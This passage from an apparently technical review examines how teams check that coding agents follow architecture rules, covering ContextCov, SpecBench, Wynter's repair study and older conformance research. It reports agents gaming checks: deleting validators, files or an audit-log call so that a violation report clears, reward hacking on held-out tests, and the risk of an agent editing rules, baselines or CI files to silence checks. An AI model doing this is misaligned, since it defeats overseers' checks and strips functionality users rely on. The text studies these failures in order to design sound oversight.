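Sharma illustrates the four kinds with the context file of VS Code. The last column gives the number of checks of each kind in the later evaluation, which used other projects.

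| Kind | Rule in VS Code's file | How the check works | Checks in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Never compile with `npm run compile` | A wrapper receives the agent's command first and blocks it | 296 |
| Source code | Put parentheses around arrow-function parameters only when necessary | A search of the parsed code finds unneeded ones | 241 |
| Dependency | The code has layers, from `base` up to `workbench` | A program inspects file locations and imports | 158 |
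| Judgement | Don't use another component's storage keys to change that component | An LLM judge reads the code and its surroundings | 93 |

An agent might break the layering rule by putting a function that tidies up file paths in `src/vs/workbench/common/`, next to the code that calls it. Sharma explains that such utilities belong in `base`, the lowest layer. ContextCov's check rejects any file in `workbench` outside four folders (`browser`, `services`, `contrib` and `api`), with a suggestion to move it to one of these or to `base`.

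The rule about storage keys covers the names under which components save their settings. If an agent working on the settings component changes the terminal's saved font size directly, the two components become linked without any import between them. A checker would have to know which component owns each key, so ContextCov leaves this check to a judge. The judge's verdict may well be wrong, so it is only a warning and doesn't block the change.

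The shop's Decision 1 would presumably get a dependency check. Decision 3 would probably need a judge, because the storage region is set in a deployment file and ContextCov's source-code checks parse only five programming languages.

### Strict readings and their false alarms

VS Code's file lists and briefly describes four workbench folders. It doesn't forbid others, but the generated check treats the list as complete. In Sharma's example, the existing code that calls the new function is in `workbench/common/`, which isn't one of the four, so the check would flag that code too if it ran on the whole repository.

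ContextCov is deliberately strict. Given the instruction "Use pnpm", it blocks three other programs for installing JavaScript libraries (npm, yarn and bun) everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that developers can override a false alarm or write the rule more precisely, whereas violations that a lenient check misses accumulate unnoticed.

The argument is stronger when a person receives the alarm, because an agent may change correct code until the alarm stops, and then nobody learns that the check was wrong. Sharma suggests that an agent could propose a correction to the context file when a rule seems too broad. A person should approve each correction, as with additions to a baseline.

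In the evaluation, the checks reported 5,435 possible violations in the existing code of 12 projects. Human annotators confirmed 82.8% of a random sample of 384, so about one alarm in six was false. Sharma didn't measure recall.

*TellOnce* (2026) describes a more cautious approach for rules learned from users' corrections. Before a generated check takes effect, the system tests it on three to nine cases, which include code that complies, code that violates the rule and code to which the rule doesn't apply. A rule without a reliable check remains as advice. For Decision 2, one test case could be a function that reads a customer record without changing it. A check that flagged the function for lacking a log entry would fail the test before it could mislead an agent.

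### What ContextCov's evaluation shows

Sharma tested ContextCov on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from 12 mostly Python projects. An agent running GPT-5.2 attempted each issue under three conditions: with the instructions alone, with feedback from a critic model (Claude Opus 4.5), and with feedback from ContextCov. Each kind of feedback could run for up to five rounds.

| | Instructions only | Critic model | ContextCov |
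|---|---|---|---|
| Final patches with no violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Average violations per patch | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Issues solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per issue | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The 88.3% figure calls for caution because the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored the patches. If a check wrongly forbids something, the agent with feedback removes it and gets a clean score, while the agent without feedback gets a violation. A real violation that the checks miss counts against neither agent. The result shows that agents can satisfy the checks when they see the failures, but it is weaker evidence that the code is closer to what the projects' developers wanted.

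The critic model also assessed the final patches against the same instructions, which is the closest thing to an independent score. It found no problem in 30.1% of ContextCov's patches and 29.2% of those written with instructions only. Sharma concludes that the critic and the checks flag different kinds of problems. But the improvement may also be largely confined to what the checks measure. Nobody assessed the critic's accuracy on these patches, so we can't tell from the evaluation which explanation is right.

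The critic model's 50.3% may not be comparable with the other two figures. For the patches written with the critic's feedback, ContextCov's checks and the critic reportedly gave identical results, with 151 of 300 patches clean and an average of 1.01 violations. The two methods disagree widely about the other patches, so an exact match on both numbers is unlikely to be a coincidence. The critic's scores may have been entered twice by mistake. If so, the evaluation is not evidence that a critic makes compliance worse than no feedback.

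The context files are another limitation. The issues predate coding agents, so Sharma had a language model write an AGENTS.md for each project from its contributor guides, style settings and automated test configuration. Rules from these sources are probably easier to turn into checks than rules in ordinary context files. Cai and colleagues judged that a simple script could check only about a quarter of the rules in ordinary files. Most of Sharma's checks also concerned commands and code style.

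The increase in solved issues is encouraging but uncertain. With ContextCov, the agent solved 22 issues that it didn't solve with instructions alone, but failed on 9 that it solved with instructions alone. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is weak evidence because Sharma made three comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. In Pylint, the project with the most checks (135), the number of solved issues fell from three to none out of six. Six issues are too few to show that the checks caused the drop, but a team with that many checks should watch for a similar one.

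### Checks made from discussions and plans

Lucena, Alves and Brunet (2025), in *Language Models as Architectural Gatekeepers*, tested whether a model could turn developers' remarks about design into tests. They had GPT-4o write 30 rules in the style of real discussions, rather than using real remarks. The rules covered six common design patterns, and Codestral, a model specialised in programming, then wrote a Java test for each.

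Of the 30 tests, 29 compiled, 19 passed on the sample projects and 23 checked what the rule required. The researchers traced all 11 failures to mistakes in the tests. One rule concerned an adapter, a class that lets other code use an existing class through the interface that code expects. The rule required the adapter to contain the existing class instead of inheriting from it. The generated test failed because it prohibited inheriting from the expected interface, which the adapter was right to do.

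Lucena and colleagues didn't give the tests to an agent, but an agent with this failing test might break a correct adapter to make it pass. Two other tests passed but checked something unrelated to their rules, so they would give false reassurance. Before an agent relies on a generated test, someone should confirm that it fails on a known violation and passes on correct code.

*CodeSpec* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that generates checks from its own plan. The agent splits a feature request into smaller requirements and works out which functions and classes must connect to fulfil each one. It then generates checks that these parts exist, connect as planned and pass the right data. It also generates checks of the feature's behaviour. The agent edits the code until every check passes or it runs out of steps.

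Canedo cites this work's finding that agents passed 71.8% of the tests with executable checks and 43.8% with the same kind of plan as text. These figures cover only those of the 30 tasks that had instructions of 3,000 to 5,000 words. On tasks with shorter instructions, the two methods did about equally well. Across all 30 tasks, removing the architecture checks lowered the share of tests passed from 70.7% to 66.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

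These percentages measure whether the features work, not whether the code follows a project's recorded decisions. The agent's plan may contradict one of those decisions. For example, an agent that planned Patch A would generate a check that web calls the database driver, and Patch A would pass it.

### Developers' experience with feedback

*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, describes how one developer built an internal dashboard with agents. The developer gave the agents hardly any written guidance on code quality and relied on checks, which the article calls sensors. One set of dependency-cruiser rules controlled which layers could import which, and each error message explained the layers. The agents broke these rules a handful of times and corrected themselves after reading the messages. The rules initially didn't cover code in new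 folders, so the developer added a rule requiring every new file to be in a known folder.

For some other checks, the agent could suppress a warning if it gave a reason, or slightly raise a limit. The developer found these exceptions a good place to start reviewing. The agent often raised the limit on a function's complexity, the only limit whose message didn't explain that raising it should be rare. When the developer pressed the agent, it suggested good ways to simplify the code. A team that lets agents make exceptions should therefore state in the message when an exception is justified.

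Some repairs moved a problem elsewhere. Limits on file and function length led the agent to split the code into smaller pieces, which was often useful. But in the web pages, this splitting also produced growing chains of small components that passed long lists of values to one another. The length checks showed an improvement even though the code between the components became harder to follow.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the same approach at OpenAI, where agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months. Custom checks enforced a fixed order of layers, and their error messages included repair instructions. The agents still copied poor patterns from existing code, and the team spent every Friday cleaning up until it gave that work to agents. Neither account gives the number of violations or compares the results with a similar project without checks. Lopopolo acknowledges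 that the team doesn't yet know how the architecture will hold up over years.

### How a repair can turn Patch A into Patch B

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often agents repair a violation after a report. The experiment used 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects, with 31 planted defects, most of which broke project rules. Agents received either a general request to review and fix the changes or a checker's report giving the location and goal of each repair. The table shows the results for nine pull requests that broke architecture rules, a category that also covers missing required tests. Each model attempted every pull request five times under each condition.

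| Model | Repaired after a general request | Repaired after a report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 45 | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13 of 45 | 45 of 45 |

A separate program scored these repairs, so the result is less circular than ContextCov's. However, the same team built both programs, and Wynter's company sells the checker. The checker also had the relevant rules, which agents given a general request often had to guess. The gains are still far larger than those Yu and colleagues saw when they gave agents the constraints without pointing to the offending code. Telling agents exactly where the problem is probably explains part of that difference.

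For Patch A, a report like Wynter's might read:

```
Rule:   Only storage may use the database driver (ADR 1).
Found:  AddressForm.save calls java.sql.Connection.prepareStatement
        (AddressForm.java:41)
Goal:   Keep the address form working. Save the address through
        customers and storage.
```

Suppose the original function in web saves the address and then logs the change through customers:

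```java
void save(long id, String address) {
    var update = connection.prepareStatement("UPDATE customers ...");
    // fills in the address and runs the command
    customers.logChange(id, "address changed");   // calls audit
}
```

The agent replaces the whole body with one call and adds a function to customers:

```java
// In web
void save(long id, String address) {
    customers.changeAddress(id, address);
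}

// In customers
void changeAddress(long id, String address) {
    storage.saveAddress(id, address);
}
```

The form works, web no longer uses the driver, and the report is empty. But the agent removed the log call along with the old body, and the new function doesn't replace it. The agent may have assumed that customers logs every change automatically. It has turned Patch A into Patch B. A correct repair would add one line to `changeAddress` that calls audit.

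Something similar happened in 21 of the Python repairs that Wynter's scoring program had accepted. The planted violation was a forbidden import between layers, in a class that describes data. The agents deleted the validator, a function that checks the data, so the import was no longer needed. Nothing else in the code performed that check, so the repairs corrected the layering but removed the new behaviour.

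Agents sometimes deleted entire files for the same reason. Claude Fable 5.1 removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs after a general request. It still did so in 17 runs when it received reports from a checker that didn't look for deleted files, and in none when the checker also reported deletions. The deletion check didn't cover the missing validators, because the files that had contained them still existed.

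### Checks that the agent doesn't see

A held-out check is one whose results the agent never sees while it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used held-out checks on 30 large programming tasks. The agents could run tests of single features, but not the held-out tests, which combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might try joining tables and grouping results separately, and a held-out test would try both in one query.

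The models passed nearly all the visible tests but fewer of the held-out ones. In the worst runs, the gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and reached 100 points for some programs above 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which means meeting a measure without achieving its purpose. An agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap. In either case, someone who looked only at the visible tests would overestimate how well the program works.

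The shop could hold out a test that changes an address and checks for a new entry in the audit log. Patch A would pass and the repaired version would fail, which would show that the repair had removed the logging. If someone shows the agent this failure, the test is no longer held out, and the team would need another for the next round, perhaps one that changes a name or phone number.

If the agent repairs its code before committing, a reviewer might miss the lost log call. The final patch won't show the call as deleted, because the shop's main code never contained it. The patch will show only a new function that saves an address. The system that runs the checks should therefore keep a copy of the code each time it reports a violation. A person, or an LLM judge given ADR 2, could then compare that copy with the repaired code and see the missing call as a deleted line.

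Mutation testing can show beforehand whether the existing tests would detect such a loss. It makes small deliberate changes to the code and records which ones cause no test to fail. In one file of the dashboard on Fowler's website, the tests ran every statement, yet 13 such changes caused no failures. The shop's team could delete the log call from an existing function such as `changeName` and run the tests. If they still pass, they don't check that the function follows Decision 2.

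A single clean or nearly clean report isn't a good reason to stop checking. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), an agent compared a large program with a fixed specification over 17 rounds and made 116 corrections. It made only 2 in the fifth round, but 7 in the sixth and 8 in the seventh. Some of those later corrections may have fixed problems that earlier ones introduced.

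An incomplete report can make an agent do worse. In one of Wynter's pull requests, a change to a function broke four calls, and the checker reported only one. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call in four of five runs, although it had fixed all four in every run without the checker. Wynter suggests telling agents to look for related problems beyond those in the report. The shop's instruction should also cover decisions that have no check, such as the storage region in Patch C.

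## What happens after a violation is reported

An agent that receives a report during its task usually acts on it, because clearing the report is part of the task. People who receive a report have to fit it in with their other work. Researchers who followed up on reports in several companies found that most of the violations were still in place months later.

### Violations that people found and left in place

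*Real-Time Reflexion Modelling in Architecture Reconciliation* (Buckley, Ali and colleagues, 2015) studied five Java systems of 38,000 to 2.2 million lines of code at four financial companies with large offices in Ireland. Four software architects and one senior developer each spent one to two hours comparing a system they knew well with its intended structure. They used JITTAC, a tool that updates a reflexion model whenever the user drags another piece of code onto the diagram.

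The five participants found 20 unexpected edges between components, a few of which came from mistakes in the mapping. In follow-up interviews four to seven months later, two participants had removed none of the violations and nobody had removed more than half. Nobody planned to deal with the remaining ones.

Even these figures overstate how much code changed, because editing the diagram also removes a violation. Three of the five changed the diagram and only one changed the code, by redirecting a small group of calls to an existing interface. In two systems, developers objected that using the proper interfaces would make the program too slow, and the architects gave in. The architect who had changed some code accepted another violation because it was widespread and didn't seem to harm the system's goals.

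Participants said they left some violations alone because they lacked people, new features took priority, and the violations were deeply embedded in the code. One architect was keen to clean up the code but found it hard to justify the time to management. Ali, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *Architecture consistency*, heard similar reasons from 19 experienced engineers, who said that the effects of such violations are hard to quantify and that customers hardly ever notice them.

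An earlier study shows a risk of changing the diagram. In *Assessing Architectural Drift in Commercial Software Development*, Rosik, Le Gear and colleagues (2010) followed a small, informal team while it built a new commercial system. According to Buckley and colleagues, this was at IBM, and the researchers checked the code every four to five months for two years. The reports didn't lead the team to remove any violations, but the team did change the diagram, partly to make room for an older component and partly to hide a few violations that looked trivial. The hidden violations then grew, and the diagram couldn't show this because one edge allows any number of dependencies.

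The IBM study proposed alerting developers as they introduce a violation, which suggests the researchers saw the delay as part of the problem. JITTAC can give such alerts, but the study at the financial companies used only its features for architects, so it didn't test them.

### A check that blocks the merge

*Introducing an Architectural Conformance Process in Continuous Integration* (Pinto, Terra and colleagues, 2017) describes ArchCI, a tool that blocks a change from being merged if it breaks an architecture rule. ArchCI runs as part of continuous integration, in which a server automatically checks each change a developer submits to the shared repository. The rules are written in DCL, the constraint language described earlier. If a developer marks a rule as technical debt (a known problem left for later), ArchCI only warns about violations of that rule.

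A team of three in Brazil used ArchCI from August to October 2015 while moving a web application for controlling remote cameras to a new code base. The team began with 8 rules and added more over six releases, for a total of 44.

| Release | Rules in force | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 23 | 13 |
| 5 | 28 | 9 |
| 6 | 42 | 0 |

All 42 violations were fixed before the next release, usually on the same day, and the team never used the debt option. The corrections were small, and none changed the program's total length by more than eight lines.

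It is unclear what happened to the six violations in the third release. The published history lists only one correction, the removal of a rule, but attributes the violations to three other rules that stayed in force. The team clearly fixed the remaining 36 violations in the code.

Nearly half of the violations (20) broke the same rule, that only the data-access classes could use a certain database library. This rule resembles the shop's Decision 1. Developers broke it in three releases, partly because they were copying old code that already broke it. One developer said that knowing the rules helped the team avoid new violations, which may explain why the last release had none. A coding agent wouldn't remember the rule in its next session unless someone added it to the agent's context file.

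### Why the outcomes differed

| | Financial companies | IBM | Camera project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Existing systems, up to more than ten years old | New system | New code base of about 8,500 to 13,700 lines |
| When reports arrived | Once, after the code was in use | Every four to five months | At each attempt to merge |
| Effect of a report | Advice | Advice | Blocked the merge |
| Who dealt with it | Architects, who needed support from developers and managers | A small, informal team | One developer, who also wrote the rules |
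| Outcome | At most half removed after four to seven months | None removed in two years | All gone before the next release |

Blocking may explain the difference, since the camera team couldn't merge its code until the check passed, but timing could also explain much of it. A developer who gets a report on the day of a change still remembers the change, and no other code depends on it yet. The camera team also added rules gradually, so it never faced more than 13 violations at once. Its code was less than a hundredth the size of the largest financial system.

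The camera team also had one experienced developer who both wrote the rules and corrected the violations, so nobody had to persuade anyone else. The architects at the financial companies could see a violation but often needed other people's time to remove it.

These differences occurred together, so the studies can't show which mattered most. Blocking may not be essential, judging by another company that Buckley and colleagues describe. It made conformance checks a standard part of its work on a family of related products and had a formal process for removing violations from products already in use. The number of violations fell over time. Its developers may have had a stronger motive than most to fix violations, because the products share code.

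Teams that use agents can easily justify blocking merges that violate a rule as precise as Decision 1. The agent can fix the violation immediately, so the usual objection, lack of time, is weaker. An LLM judge's verdict is a poor basis for blocking if most of its alarms are false, because people would soon get used to overriding it.

### Projects where nobody checks

Many teams never get a violation report because they don't check whether their code conforms to the architecture. In *Perceptions of 395 Developers on Software Architecture's Documentation and Conformance* (2016), Melo, Santos and colleagues surveyed 58 professionals, 31 of whom did no conformance checking. They interviewed 14 of the 58, then asked 337 other developers on GitHub whether they agreed with the conclusions. More than 85% of the 337 agreed that tools for conformance checking are rarely used, and more than 70% agreed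 that people who do check usually do so without tools.

The second survey had a response rate of under 8% and asked for opinions about general practice, so it doesn't measure how many projects run a checker. It also predates coding agents. The respondents' reasons are still informative. They said the tools were complex and needed detailed specifications, and one said that everyone assumes the code follows the architecture until a violation causes a problem. Melo and colleagues also blame having no one responsible for the architecture, which fits the difference in ownership between the camera project and the financial companies.

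Another respondent said that violations weren't yet frequent or harmful enough to justify routine checks. That judgement may not hold for a team that merges dozens of agent patches a week, even if agents break rules no more often per patch than people do.

### Four responses to a report

A team can respond to a report by fixing the code, changing the architectural decision, granting an exception or dismissing the report as false. If an agent wrote the code, it can help with any of these, but fixing the code is the only one it should carry out without a person's prior approval.

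| Response | What changes | What the agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the code | The patch | Write the fix | The reviewer of the patch |
| Change the decision | The ADR, then the rules and context file | Propose the change and its reasons | The people responsible for the decision |
| Grant an exception | The baseline | Explain why the code needs one | Someone who knows the decision |
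| Dismiss the report | The rule or the mapping, if either is wrong | Show why the report is wrong | The owner of the checks |

**Fixing the code** is the right default for Patch A, because the address form works just as well through customers and storage. The reviewer should confirm that the repair kept the call to the audit log.

**Changing the decision** makes sense if it no longer serves its purpose. Suppose the shop's product pages load too slowly when every request goes through storage. The team might let web read product data directly, as two of the financial companies did when speed mattered more than clean interfaces. It should then write a new ADR that supersedes ADR 1 and gives the measured delay. If it changes only the diagram or the rule, the next agent to read ADR 1 will still find the old decision.

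**Granting an exception** leaves the decision in force. The shop might accept a direct write in one file until it finishes a planned change to storage. The baseline entry should state the reason for the exception and the date or condition that ends it, so that people know when to revisit it.

**Dismissing a report** is appropriate when the code complies and the check is wrong. The shop's ArchUnit rule bans all of java.sql, which includes the date-and-time class Timestamp. A page that uses Timestamp to display when an order arrived would break the rule without accessing the database. The owner of the checks should narrow the rule. Adding the page to the baseline would suppress this report, but the rule would still raise the same false alarm on other pages.

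Developers can easily mistake a badly written check for a bad architectural decision. In the camera project, the developer removed a rule that caused many violations. Pinto and colleagues later pointed out that the rule did not exempt Java's standard library, which almost every class uses. Someone who deletes a rule because its check is faulty may also discard a decision that the team still wants.

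### Who should own the checking files

An agent that can edit the decision record, the mapping, the rules or the baseline can make a report disappear without fixing anything. For Patch A, depending on how the shop runs its checks, one line could be enough:

```
Decision record:  ADR 1, status: Accepted -> Superseded
Mapping:          src/account/*  ->  storage
Rules:            exempt packages: shop.storage, shop.web
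Baseline:         add AddressForm.save -> java.sql.Connection
```

Each of these edits can look like routine maintenance, but it means that the agent has approved its own work.

These files therefore need an owner other than the agent whose code they check. The owner doesn't have to be a full-time architect, and the camera team had nobody with that title. In a one-developer project, that developer is the owner and has to read every change to these files, even when skimming the rest of a patch. Owners can still loosen a rule, but they should do so knowingly and record the reason.

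Hosting services such as GitHub let a team require a particular person's approval for changes to listed files. The list should also include itself and the file that starts the checks, which an agent could otherwise edit to switch them off. The agent needs its own account, because it could approve its own changes if it used the owner's.

When a submission changes ArchCI's rule file, the tool checks the whole project against the updated rules. This catches old code that breaks a new rule, as Pinto and colleagues intended, but a patch that adds a forbidden import and also relaxes the rule against it would pass. A team that uses agents should test each patch against the rules already in the main branch and treat rule changes as separate submissions.

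### Using language models to clear old violations

Some teams now have agents work through violations that people never found time to fix. *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026) describes this practice in the Technology Radar, a regular guide to tools and techniques from the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Thoughtworks teams combine rule-based tools such as ArchUnit with evaluation by language models, then have the models help fix the violations. They have used this approach to enforce guidelines for the interfaces between services, among other things.

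The entry lists three lessons. A first scan can report many violations, so someone has to sort them and decide which to fix first, and language models can help. Small, focused repairs are easier to review. The team also needs another round of verification to confirm that a repair improved the system and didn't break anything.

In the shop, this would mean writing one patch for each of the three old audit files and testing the audit log before and after each patch. A single patch that moved all three files and tidied the surrounding code would take longer to review and be harder to undo. The team could also use a model to suggest which file to move first. But if the model sorts a violation into a category that nobody reads, the violation stays in the code as if the team had approved an exception, so a person should look through that category before the team discards it.

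The Radar lists the technique under "Assess", the category for ideas worth exploring, and gives no figures for violations removed or new faults introduced. The technique addresses an obstacle that the financial companies reported, because an agent can make repairs that developers don't have time to make. People still have to review those repairs, and an agent can't decide whether a violation is worth keeping for the sake of speed.

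### Reviewing how the agent worked

Reviewers mostly see an agent's work as a diff, which shows the lines a patch adds and removes. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that diffs hide architectural change because they omit the agent's plan and the steps that led to the code. It calls the growing divergence between what agents do and the intended architecture "agentic entropy". It also argues that reviewers who can't keep up with the volume of changes gradually lose their understanding of the system, which makes the next violation harder to notice.

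The paper proposes three additions to ordinary review:

- a machine-readable statement of the project's design rules, to which the agent must relate its plans
- a record of the agent's reasoning and its use of tools
- a graph of these steps that marks where the agent's stated intentions conflict with the rules

Its example closely resembles Patch A. A user asks for a cache to speed up a product catalogue, and the agent fills the cache by querying the database directly from the request-handling code. The code passes its tests, but the system flags a conflict with the design because the agent's recorded plan includes querying the database directly to reduce delay.

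The example is hypothetical, and the paper leaves it to future work to measure how much reviewers benefit. Reviewers could also see the import in the diff, and a rule like the shop's ArchUnit test would catch it without any record of the agent's reasoning. The record would help more with a violation that involves no forbidden import, such as sending database commands through an allowed function. Even then, comparing stated intentions with the rules works only if the agent states the relevant intention.

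A record of the agent's reasons could be more useful once a check has found the violation. If the agent bypassed storage to reduce delay, the team can measure the delay and decide whether Decision 1 needs an exception.
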